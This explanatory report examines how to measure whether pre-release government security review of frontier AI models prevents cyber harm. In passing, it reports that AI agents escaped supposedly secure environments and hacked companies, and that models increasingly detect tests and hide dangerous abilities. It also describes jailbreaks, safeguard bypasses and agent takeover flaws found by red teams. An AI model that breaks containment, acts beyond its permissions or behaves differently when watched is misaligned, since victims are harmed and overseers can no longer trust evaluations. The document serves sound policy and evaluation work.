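# Measuring whether pre-release security review of AI models prevents cyber harm

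## What pre-release security review does

In a pre-release security review, a government body, or others acting on its behalf, test an AI model before the developer makes it widely available. The testers assess how much the model could help someone break into computer systems and how well its safeguards prevent this. The United States and the United Kingdom both run such reviews, concentrating on frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a few companies have the money and computing power to build them.

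A single general-purpose model can draft letters, write software and explain chemistry, and its developer cannot list all of its abilities in advance. Some become known only when somebody tests for them.

### Why hacking became the main concern

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but held the model back from the public because it was so good at finding serious flaws in software. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, attributes a shift in White House policy to that announcement. The Trump administration had earlier scrapped security-review measures as too burdensome, but it now expanded voluntary testing and considered requiring review of all new models. Anthropic's chief executive visited Washington that month. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes the investor David Sacks, a presidential adviser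 on technology, as saying of the visit that the chief executive "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon".

A security flaw is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the program should forbid. Once the flaw is found, the program's maker can repair it, and an intruder can use it to get in. A model that finds many flaws therefore helps both attackers and defenders, and it matters a good deal who has it first. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), compares such models to sensors and lasers, which governments watch because they have both civilian and military uses. Because attackers could use these models too, the US system arranges for chosen defenders to get a model early, in addition to testing it.

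### What reviewers do

Reviewers measure capability by giving the model tasks, such as finding flaws in software, and scoring how far it gets. If the model refuses a task, reviewers can't tell whether it could have done it, so developers sometimes supply a version with weaker safeguards, as SecureWorld reported in *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

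Reviewers also attack the model's safeguards, which are measures that stop it from helping with harmful requests, such as training it to refuse, filtering questions and answers, and checking who holds an account. A red team is a group of people or programs that attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses. Capability and safeguards have to be assessed together, because a very capable model with effective safeguards may do less damage than a weaker one that anyone can persuade to help with harmful requests.

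Reviewers send the developer their findings. A finding is a weakness or dangerous ability that they have documented and can reproduce. Reproducibility makes a finding useful because the developer can repeat the test after a change to see whether the repair worked. A finding makes the model less dangerous only if someone acts on it. SecureWorld describes an early case in which government testers found ways past Anthropic's safeguards and the company closed them.

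### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed the order that governs the US system, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Department of War (the order's name for the defense department) and Homeland Security sixty days to build the review scheme. The Department of War was to act through the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals-intelligence service, and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

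The departments' first task was to develop a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold on those tests. A model that passes the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The order does not define the term further, as the Congressional Research Service told Congress in July, so outsiders cannot work out which models it covers.

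*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that nobody outside government checks the standard or how it is applied. If the benchmark misses a kind of hacking ability, a model strong in that ability will fall below the threshold, and no independent body is in a position to notice. The paper proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors, because they have secure facilities and take no money from the developers. It also says that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, which slightly overstates the overlap, since the order shares the drafting among three departments.

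The second task was to create a voluntary framework. Developers can use it to ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to select "trusted partners" who will get the model early. The order links this early access to the security of critical infrastructure. It also lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that should get better tools, including covered models.

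The order allows the government up to thirty days with a model before the date on which the developer plans to give it to "other trusted partners". News reports, including O'Brien's, usually describe the thirty days as a period before public release, but public release comes after the partners get the model, if the developer decides on a general release. The order sets no minimum length for the government's access and no length for the partners' access.

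Section 3(c) rules out reading any of this as a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so developers may choose not to participate. The Congressional Research Service notes that major developers might decline to take part, the criteria for covered models might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find important problems. Officials are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the text doesn't require developers to fix a weakness or delay a release, or require the government to record whether they do either.

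In June 2026, review was less voluntary in practice than in the text of the order. Anthropic took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline within days of unveiling them, to comply with a government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. On 26 June it announced that the government would let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI said it was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI called the arrangement temporary and said such a process should not become the long-term default. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the result as a de facto licensing system. Officials who can hold up a release have more power to reduce harm than the order formally gives them, but part of any effect the programme has then comes from that pressure and would have occurred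 without any testing.

The order also told agencies to harden federal networks, set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, and made crimes committed with AI a priority for prosecutors. These measures began in the same weeks as review, so if cyber harm falls after June 2026, review will be only one of several possible explanations.

### The testing bodies

The US government's specialist testing centre is older than the order. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency inside the Commerce Department, and began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He also shifted its focus more towards the commercial potential of AI while keeping its work on safety and vulnerabilities, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands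 its AI Safety Institute* (2025).

By October 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (Reuters, 2026, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). NIST now uses that name on its website. The change matches the president's preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence", which the State Department has extended to its emails, speeches and official titles (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*). Nearly all the writing about the centre's tests still uses the older initials, CAISI.

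CAISI reviews models under agreements with their developers. Under its early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, NIST was to receive major new models both before and after their public release. On 5 May 2026 the centre announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, so its agreements covered every major US frontier developer. Officials from across the government can take part through a task force at the centre, in classified settings where necessary. NIST later removed its press release about the new agreements from its website, according to an editor's note at Cybersecurity Dive.

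CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld. That total includes tests of unreleased systems and of models already in circulation, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model that anyone can download. The total does not show how many assessments took place before release, how many produced a finding, or how many led to changes in the model. When the May agreements came out, Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, said the centre should publish what it tests for as well as the names of the companies it tests with.

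The centre is also small and unsettled. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the directorship after four days when White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. In June a House committee advanced a bill to give the centre a basis in law, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In October Reuters relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House, and in November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report there informally. Critics fear that politics will influence the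 findings, while others expect the move to bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Under the order, the NSA's director makes the key decision, and the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, is only consulted.

The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the science and technology department, and renamed in 2025. It does the same three jobs as the American reviewers, measuring capability, attacking safeguards and reporting to the developer. Like CAISI, it depends on developers' consent and has no power to forbid a release. The American budget comparison implies that AISI spends roughly $80 million a year. NIST lists a joint pre-deployment test by the two bodies from before either changed its name, and a later joint project from after both had.

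That cooperation is now uncertain. Most of the models that AISI would want to see before release come from American companies, and it is unclear whether the US framework would let foreign governments count as trusted partners. Conner lists among his open questions whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments at all.

### What is public and what is not

The White House declared the voluntary framework complete at the start of August 2026 but would not disclose its contents. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, and observers had expected to read it, as Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A White House official responded that the government did not have to broadcast a document to everyone just because it was unclassified.

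People briefed at White House meetings told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it defines neither of those phrases clearly. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the review period, the government must keep a model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log who does. Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they would release. These accounts are second-hand and anonymous, but how close the tested version is to the released one affects how to read the results, because a test of an early version may miss weaknesses in the final one.

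It is equally unclear who takes part. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) found that the thresholds and the list of trusted partners were unknown to the public and to much of the industry. Later in August, the NSA's deputy director described the agency's part in the programme but did not name the companies involved (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

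Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, went to court on 1 September to obtain the text. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's argument that the executive branch is choosing which products companies may release, and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or the public. The government replied on 30 October that it had identified 30 relevant records, 60 pages in all, and was withholding every page, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One record is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government's grounds for withholding it included a national security exemption, which seems inconsistent with the official's remark in August.

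Twenty-eight of the thirty withheld records listed in the index are messages to AI companies that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest of these messages dates from 25 June, so officials were already clearing partners five weeks before the framework existed. An evaluator who took August as the start of the programme would count some of its activity in the "before" period, making any before-and-after comparison less clear.

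CAISI is publishing fewer test results too. In August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped releasing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. NIST's site does carry an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released that month, so the stop was not total. The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where a federal agency runs crash tests and shares the data. Anyone can compare a car's test score with its later record on the road. To do the same for frontier models, people outside government would need to know which models the reviewers tested, when, and what they found.

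### The harm that did not happen

Even full publication would leave a harder problem, because a review succeeds by preventing attacks, and prevented attacks leave no record. Here, the counterfactual means what would have happened without the review, and averted harm means the harm expected without the review minus the harm expected with it.

An example with invented figures shows how the terms work. If nobody clears a house's gutters in autumn, there is a 20 per cent chance that the cellar floods in winter, and a flood costs £5,000. The expected harm is 0.20 × £5,000, or £1,000. Clearing the gutters cuts the chance to 5 per cent and the expected harm to £250, so it averts £750 of expected harm a year.

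The householder never sees that £750, only a dry cellar, which would have stayed dry in four winters out of five even with the gutters full of leaves. To learn whether clearing the gutters is worth the money, the householder needs to estimate what would have happened with them blocked, perhaps from neighbours who never clear theirs or from the years before the work began. Without that estimate, the householder may conclude from a run of dry winters that clearing the gutters never mattered, an error known as the preparedness paradox.

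Developers test their own models and build their own safeguards, which makes it harder to imagine what would have happened without government review. The relevant comparison is between a model checked by both the government and its developer and the same model checked by its developer alone. For example, Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April, two months before the order. A fair account of the programme has to exclude any harm this prevented, because the company made that decision itself.

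Attackers can also use other models. SecureWorld reports that researchers have found software flaws with weaker, widely available models about as reliably as with the famous ones. If a review makes one model useless to a criminal, who then switches to another, the review has worked as a test but prevented little or no harm. The leaked exclusion of open models makes that more likely, because criminals can obtain those models without passing any company's checks.

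Averted harm can also be negative, meaning that review causes more harm than it prevents. A month's delay may keep a useful tool from defenders who would have used it to repair their systems. The Congressional Research Service also says that a government that collects sensitive details of unreleased models, along with data on cyber threats, gives hostile actors a new target. An estimate of the harm that occurs with review should include both effects.

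SecureWorld suggests judging CAISI by whether its assessments change what companies release and how they release it. This is a better measure than the number of models tested, but a changed release does not necessarily prevent an attack, so showing that reviews reduce cyber harm would require further evidence.

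## Stating how a review is supposed to reduce harm

A changed release prevents an attack only if several other things happen afterwards, and those things depend on what the review changed. People who say that a review works may mean that the developer repaired a safeguard, held back a model, or took more care because it expected a test. They may also mean that defenders fixed their software in time, or that officials acted on what they learned. A programme can achieve one of these and fail at the rest. Evaluators need to know which claim its supporters are making, where that claim is most likely to fail, and what the developer would have done without the government's involvement.

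### Repairing a safeguard

Testers find a way past a safeguard and report it. The developer changes the safeguard, the change still works after release, and people who would have exploited the weakness can't. This is the best documented way a review is supposed to reduce harm, largely because developers publish their successes.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes more than a dozen detailed reports that UK AISI sent the company in the months around two product launches. OpenAI responded by making product fixes, changing how it enforced its policies, and retraining its filters. This work concerned biological misuse, so it is evidence about the review process more than about hacking.

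The American centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites and software for its user. An attacker could have used them to take over the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other sites. The centre's demonstration attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. But the product had already been released when the centre was testing it, so the case provides little evidence for the value of review before release.

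The weakest part of this reasoning is the assumption that fixing one vulnerability stops the attacker. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. It also reports that, for certain kinds of request, the expert effort needed to break two models released six months apart differed fortyfold. A repair may therefore make an attack harder without ruling it out. Some repairs also protect against more attacks than others. Government testers once gave Anthropic a universal jailbreak, which is a single technique that defeats a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company rebuilt the architecture of its safeguards instead of blocking only that technique.

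Developers would still have found some of these flaws without government testing. OpenAI mentions more than 5,000 hours of other testing of its biological safeguards, and Anthropic pays members of the public to report flaws. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists nine outside testers for one model, including both government bodies. At least one of the private testers also looked at network attacks and software flaws.

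### Delaying or restricting a release

If a review finds a dangerous ability, the developer may delay the release or limit who gets the model. Fewer attackers then have that ability for a while. The delay prevents harm, rather than just postponing it, only if someone uses the time to improve defences or safeguards.

This route fails when attackers can get the same ability elsewhere. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes how this argument arose over the June directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic understood the directive to be a response to a reported way to bypass a model's safeguards. It replied that the software flaws in question were simple and that other public models could find them without any bypass. The government lifted the directive on 30 June, less than three weeks after imposing it.

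The same problem affects restrictions on the strongest models. Mythos Preview scored 68.6 per cent on the British institute's expert-level cyber tasks. On 30 April, about three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the institute published a score of 71.4 per cent for another developer's model. Riegler and colleagues accept that restrictions give defenders more time to prepare for particular attacks on particular products, but think they give less time to prepare for a whole class of ability. Some restrictions would also have happened anyway, as with Mythos Preview.

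### Giving defenders a head start

Trusted partners receive the model early, use it to find flaws in their software, and write and install patches before attackers have a comparable model. Installation is the weakest step, because a patch doesn't protect a machine until it is installed there. The time defenders have depends on how fast they patch and how soon open-weight models catch up.

Anthropic began giving selected partners early access in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, so the government programme can be credited only with partners it added or dates it brought forward. The programme may even shorten the partners' head start, because a developer with a fixed launch date could give the government thirty days that the partners would otherwise have had.

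### Taking care because a test is coming

A developer that expects government testers may spend more on safeguards before they arrive, which leaves fewer weaknesses for the testers to find. If this worked perfectly, every test would give a clean result, meaning that the testers did not find the harm they looked for. A count of findings would then make the programme look useless even though it had worked.

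All this depends on the developer believing that the test will happen and will matter. The American framework is voluntary, and a developer that can decline a test has less reason to prepare for it. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the two companies would not give the British institute their new models. It was Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

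Developers also have their own reasons to be careful. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out the company's layers of containment, blocking and monitoring. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that AI agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. One of those attacks, on the AI company Hugging Face, came in July. If OpenAI tightened its controls in August, it may have been reacting to its own accident rather than to the framework announced that month.

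### Informing the government

The AI Security Institute says its testing is meant both to help developers and to improve governments' understanding of AI's risks. Better understanding reduces harm only if somebody acts on it, which is the step most likely to fail. Officials might, for example, warn hospitals about a new kind of attack or change the order in which agencies repair their systems.

Officials clearly acted in the June episode, though they did so by easing restrictions. CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong", and the government restored access on certain conditions. If the researchers were right, the test spared defenders a needless loss of access. Officials could have learned some of this from the developer's own published tests, or by testing the model after release. The benefit of earlier review is then a few weeks' notice, whose value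 depends on how officials use it.

Each route calls for different records:

| Route | What to record | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Dates of the report and the change; retests at release and later | Another tester had already reported the flaw |
| Delay or restriction | Days of delay; the best ability on offer elsewhere during them | A comparable model was available throughout |
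| Head start | Share of partners' machines with repairs installed at public release | Most installations came after release |
| Care in advance | Weaknesses per hour of testing when each new model arrives | Developers outside the scheme improved just as much |
| Government learning | Decisions that officials took because of a test result | Officials already had the same information |

### A formula for averted loss

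The repair route is simple enough to write as a multiplication:

**Averted loss = findings × share not otherwise found in time × share of repairs that hold × chance of serious exploitation × share of attackers with no substitute tool × loss per attack**

The chance of exploitation here is the chance that somebody would have used an unrepaired flaw in a serious attack within a stated period, such as a year. "In time" means before such an attack, so a report from a member of the public two months after release may come too late.

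An invented review programme produces 10 findings. Developers and other testers would have caught 40 per cent of them in time, which leaves 6. Seventy per cent of repairs hold, so the review closes 4.2 flaws that would otherwise have stayed open. Each of these had a 5 per cent chance of leading to a serious attack, for a total of 0.21 expected attacks. Half the attackers had no other suitable tool, so the review prevents 0.105 expected attacks. At an invented loss of $200 million per attack, the expected loss averted is $21 million.

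Nobody knows the chance of exploitation to within a few percentage points. Suppose it could be anywhere from 1 to 20 per cent, and the share of attackers without a substitute anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent. With everything else unchanged, the result runs from $0.84 million to $151 million, a 180-fold range. The programme has ten findings in every case, so counting them more carefully would barely narrow the range. An official who can't narrow it may do better to use break-even analysis, which works out how high the uncertain inputs must be for the programme to cover its cost.

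Multiplying averages also hides a connection between the inputs. Few criminals may be able to find the flaws that only government experts can find. OpenAI gave the British testers access to internal tools and turned off account bans for them. It says they found some failures that malicious users would have had much more trouble finding.

The invented programme's average exploitation chance would still be 5 per cent if the four flaws that others would have caught each had an 11 per cent chance and the six that only the reviewers caught each had a 1 per cent chance. But the averted loss would fall from $21 million to $4.2 million. An evaluator should therefore estimate the chance of exploitation for the flaws that only the reviewers caught, not for all findings.

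### Measured and judged inputs

A review programme can count its findings and repeat its tests to measure how many repairs hold. It can partly measure how many flaws others would have found by having separate teams test the same model without sharing results, then checking how many flaws more than one team found. This measure leaves out people who would have found the flaws after release.

Estimating the chance of exploitation needs judgement, though testing can inform it. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, start with the hours a red team spends getting harmful requests answered. Experts then estimate how long attackers would persist and how likely they would be to succeed in a given amount of time. Combining these gives an expected level of harm.

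Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 people would spend ten hours getting past a safeguard but only 20 would spend a hundred. A repair that raises the time needed from ten hours to a hundred deters 180 of the 200, even though the safeguard can still be broken. In a real estimate, the hours would be measured, but the number of people willing to spend them would be a matter of opinion. The paper's method also covers only novices with less than $30,000, so it gives no figure for a well-funded criminal group or a foreign intelligence service.

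Expert opinion is particularly weak on quantities. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) breaks cyber risk into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate how AI would change these for one type of attack, then let them discuss their answers and estimate again. The experts disagreed far more about the numbers of attackers and attempts and the amount of damage than about probabilities, which cannot exceed one. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The $200 million per attack in the invented programme is a quantity of this kind, and varying it would widen the range well beyond 180 to one.

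### When attackers can switch

Substitution means that an attacker who can't use one tool turns to another. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions to find the cost of making each one reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, but those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. If Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro is good enough for a particular crime, fixing another weakness in Fable 5's safeguards makes that crime at most $300 more expensive.

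Being good enough is a matter of degree, and an evaluator can partly measure it by giving the same tasks to people with different tools. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing what people achieve with a model by what they achieve with conventional tools alone, and notes that red-team reports rarely include such a baseline.

To account for substitution, the evaluator should compare the unrepaired model with the next-best tool an attacker could get. Suppose, again with invented figures, that attackers complete 30 of 100 tasks with the unrepaired model and 24 with the next-best tool. Repairing the model then removes only 6 of the 30 successes, because attackers can switch tools. The evaluator should enter 0.2 in the formula instead of 0.5, which reduces the invented programme's figure from $21 million to $8.4 million.

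After the June episode, Anthropic drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that includes the same idea. According to Riegler and colleagues, a jailbreak scores zero if a publicly available tool gives an equivalent result in reasonable time and without extra expert help. Anthropic had argued in June that other models could also find the flaws its model found, so it has an interest in how such a scale works, and someone else should do the scoring.

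Because attackers can switch models, the harm that a repair prevents also depends on what other developers have repaired. If four models are equally capable, fixing one may prevent almost no harm while the other three remain unrepaired, but fixing the last may prevent a great deal. Evaluations that examine one model at a time, or add up separate estimates for each developer, will miss this effect.

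### Harmful answers and actual harm

The formula begins with findings, some of which are false. Riegler and colleagues had a group of small AI models generate 225 attacks on each of two older models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The attacks covered three tasks, two about cybercrime and one about explosives. An automated judge scored 60.9 per cent of the attacks on GPT-4o and 40 per cent of those on Claude Sonnet 4 as successful.

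One of the researchers then read every response that the judge had marked as compliant, looking for concrete steps that someone could carry out. The share that contained such steps, which the team calls the effective harm rate, was 45.8 per cent for GPT-4o and zero for Claude Sonnet 4. The judge had often mistaken Claude's neatly structured refusals for compliance. A reviewer who relied on the judge would have recorded 90 successful attacks on a model that had provided nothing usable, and the developer could then have changed refusals that needed no repair.

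The zero for Claude Sonnet 4 is less certain than the finding that GPT-4o did worse. A single person made the decisions and did not log them. Three automated graders using a published scoring scheme also rated GPT-4o worse, but put Claude Sonnet 4 at between 1.9 and 11.6 per cent. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages are of little use for evaluating current systems. But an automated success rate can still be badly wrong, and by different amounts for different models.

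A second experiment found a similar problem with tests of capability. A small model using a set of hand-built tools found all nine flaws researchers had planted in a program. Without the hand-built tools, it triggered none of the flaws and pointed to only two. The researchers had tuned the tools on that same program, so the perfect score means little, but the drop shows that much of the ability came from the tools, which would still be available if the model were restricted.

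Tests can also understate risk. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities may go undetected before release. Even a correct finding of a dangerous ability does not mean an attack would follow. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that red-team exercises usually stop once the harmful content appears and do not show whether anyone could have used it.

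### Checking the chain link by link

Evaluators of schools, health schemes and foreign aid have long dealt with programmes that have no usable comparison group. One response is theory-based evaluation, in which evaluators write down, step by step, how the programme is supposed to produce its result and then check each step against what happened. The British government's Evaluation Task Force recommends this approach for complex programmes where no counterfactual is available.

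Contribution analysis, which the evaluator John Mayne developed, is a form of this. Evaluators use it to judge whether a programme was one of the causes of a result. *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* (Befani and Mayne, 2014) sets four conditions for concluding that it was. The chain of steps from the programme to the result must be plausible, the programme must have done what it planned, the expected steps must have occurred, and the evaluator must have accounted for other influences. Outsiders can't check the second condition for the American programme while the government withholds the plan.

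Process tracing, a method from the study of historical events, supplies tests for the individual links. A hoop test checks for evidence that must exist if the explanation is true, so its absence all but rules the explanation out. A smoking-gun test checks for evidence that would be very unlikely under any other explanation. In the ChatGPT Agent case, OpenAI fixed the flaws within a day of CAISI's report, which comes close to passing a smoking-gun test for the claim that the report caused the repair. The claim that pre-release review closed those flaws fails a hoop test, because the repair came after release.

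Befani and Mayne weigh such evidence using Bayes' rule, which compares how likely the evidence would be if the explanation were true with how likely it would be if the explanation were false. Suppose, with invented figures, that an evaluator starts out 50 per cent confident that a government finding caused a repair. The records show a dated report, no earlier entry in the developer's own log, and the repair three days later. If such records would exist 80 per cent of the time when the finding was the cause and 10 per cent of the time when it wasn't, the evaluator's confidence rises to 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.05), or 89 per cent.

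Now suppose the only evidence is a company statement thanking the testers. A company might well publish one whether or not the testers' finding caused the repair, say with a 90 per cent chance if it did and 70 per cent if it didn't. The statement would then raise confidence that the finding was the cause only from 50 to 56 per cent. Most of what the public knows about repairs comes from the companies' own accounts, which are more detailed than such a statement but could also be published in either case.

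According to the *Process tracing briefing* from TASO, a British centre that evaluates higher education, unavailable evidence limits how confident an evaluator can be. If the evidence contradicts the explanation, the evaluator should revise the explanation and test the new version. The secrecy of the American framework is therefore a reason to avoid a confident verdict, but it is not evidence that the reviews fail.

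Many evaluators object that a plausible causal chain is not evidence of an effect. Howard White, who led an organisation that funds impact studies, includes a credible counterfactual among his principles for theory-based work in *Theory-Based Impact Evaluation*. The objection is especially strong for security review because attackers can switch models. Testers could find a real flaw that nobody else would have found, and the developer could fix it permanently. But if every attacker immediately moved to another model, the review would avert no loss, even though every step within the programme had worked.

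Defenders of the method reply that writing out the chain shows where evidence is missing. This is true and useful, but it mostly concedes that the method is weak at measuring the size of an effect. *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis* (Nielsen and Lemire, 2026) finds that people who commission evaluations keep asking how much a programme contributed, and that this is easier to answer using designs with a counterfactual. It also quotes two practitioners who say the method takes so much work that they can't promise a rigorous analysis of more than a few causal questions.

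An evaluator therefore has to choose which links to study. *Replace Impact Evaluation with Contribution Analysis*, from the development research institute IDS, advises picking those that a critical insider or a sceptical outsider would challenge first. For the repair route, those are the chance of exploitation and the share of attackers with no substitute, the two inputs that moved the result in the invented example from under $1 million to $151 million. Reviewers could start studying substitution now by testing each finding on the best models already on the market before they close it.

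## What a year without a major attack shows

Studying each link in a causal chain takes time, so officials who want a quicker answer will look at the attack record. If nobody has used AI in a major cyberattack by August 2027, when the American framework will be a year old, supporters of review will be tempted to credit the reviewers, and critics to say the danger was never serious.

A year without a major attack has at least three possible explanations. Review may have prevented attacks. The threat may have been small, so few attacks would have happened even without review. Or the threat may have been serious and review useless, and the year was quiet by luck. A long enough run of quiet years makes luck less likely, but it can't show whether review worked or the threat was small.

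### The preparedness paradox

The preparedness paradox, the householder's mistake about the gutters, is common in public health too. If health officials contain an outbreak early, few people die, and the low death toll then makes the containment look unnecessary. The error can also make later harm worse. People who live behind a levee may see no flood for decades, decide that the land is safe and build more houses on it. A hospital that hears of no serious cyberattack for several years might likewise put off replacing its old computers.

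During the COVID-19 pandemic many people called this the "prevention paradox", but the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose had used that name in 1981 for a different idea. He meant that most cases of a disease can come from people at low or moderate risk, because they far outnumber those at high risk. For example, older mothers are more likely to have a baby with Down's syndrome, but younger mothers have most of the babies with the condition because they have most of the babies overall. In an invented population where 1,000 people have a 10 per cent chance of a disease and 99,000 have a 1 per cent chance, the first group would have about 100 cases and the second about 990. A programme that protected only the high-risk group would miss about nine in ten cases.

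Rose's paradox concerns where cases arise, and it would hold even if everybody judged the danger correctly. It matters for security review because review covers only the few most capable models. In November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published an assessment called *AI and Cybersecurity*. In one attack it describes, a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services and stolen passwords to break into poorly protected devices. If most AI-assisted crime is like that, even perfect review of every frontier model might prevent only a small part of the harm.

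### The Year 2000 problem

The usual example of the preparedness paradox is the Year 2000 problem. To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, so a program might read "00" as 1900 and miscalculate an age, a debt or an expiry date. Governments and companies spent years finding and repairing such programs. Common estimates put the worldwide cost at $300 billion or more. When the date came, very little went wrong. An American ground station that processed spy-satellite data failed temporarily. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women, and staff took months to notice. But the power stayed on and the banks opened, and many people concluded that the problem had been a false alarm.

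Sceptics of Y2K spending had a better argument than the lack of major failures. Italy and Russia had spent far less than the United States and Britain and started later, yet suffered no obvious disaster. Many American schools and small businesses also hadn't finished their repairs. If places that barely prepared did about as well as places that spent heavily, much of the spending looks like waste.

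Defenders of the repairs replied that these places had less to repair. The United States and Britain had computerised early and ran more old, custom-built programs in banks and government offices. Countries that spent little also benefited from what others spent, because customers everywhere could get repaired versions of software products and latecomers could copy methods already developed elsewhere. A small firm could also correct an invoice dated 1900 by hand, which was impractical for a national payment system with millions of transactions.

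Shared repairs can badly distort a comparison between countries. Suppose two countries would each have 1,000 serious failures without repairs. The first country pays for repairs that prevent 900 of its own failures, and 700 of those repairs also each prevent a failure in the second country, which uses the same products. The first country is left with 100 failures and the second with 300. Someone comparing the two would conclude that the first country's spending had prevented 200 failures, when it had prevented 1,600 across both countries.

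These replies are convincing for banks and payment systems, where failures would have spread, but much less so for schools and small firms, which could often have waited for something to break. Most likely, repairs to central systems averted a lot of harm, and a good part of the remaining spending was unnecessary.

Engineers could also set the clock on a copy of a system forward to 2000 and watch an unrepaired program fail, so they didn't need to compare countries to learn what would have happened to that program. AI testers can show that an unrepaired safeguard fails when they attack it, but they can't show that a real attack would have followed. The year 2000 was certain to arrive, while an attacker may never turn up or may use another model.

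### One quiet year and Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule can also show how far a quiet year should change somebody's mind, once the evaluator knows how likely such a year was under each explanation. For rare events that happen independently of each other, statisticians usually use the Poisson distribution, in which the chance of no events in a year is e^(−r). Here r is the average number of events a year and e is about 2.718. The attack rates in this table are invented:

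| Explanation | Major attacks a year without review | Major attacks a year with review | Chance of one quiet year | Chance of ten quiet years in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review worked | 0.2 | 0.1 | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| The threat was small | 0.1 | 0.1 | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| Luck | 0.2 | 0.2 | 81.9% | 13.5% |

If review halves the rate of major attacks from 0.2 to 0.1 a year, a year without one is 1.105 times as likely as it would be if review had no effect (90.5 ÷ 81.9). An official who began at even odds between these two possibilities should move from 50 to 52.5 per cent confidence that review halves the rate. Ten quiet years would favour that conclusion by 2.7 to 1, raising the official's confidence to 73 per cent, and reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take thirty. Even if review stopped every attack, the first quiet year would favour that explanation over no effect by only 1.22 to 1, because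 most years are quiet anyway at a rate of 0.2 attacks a year.

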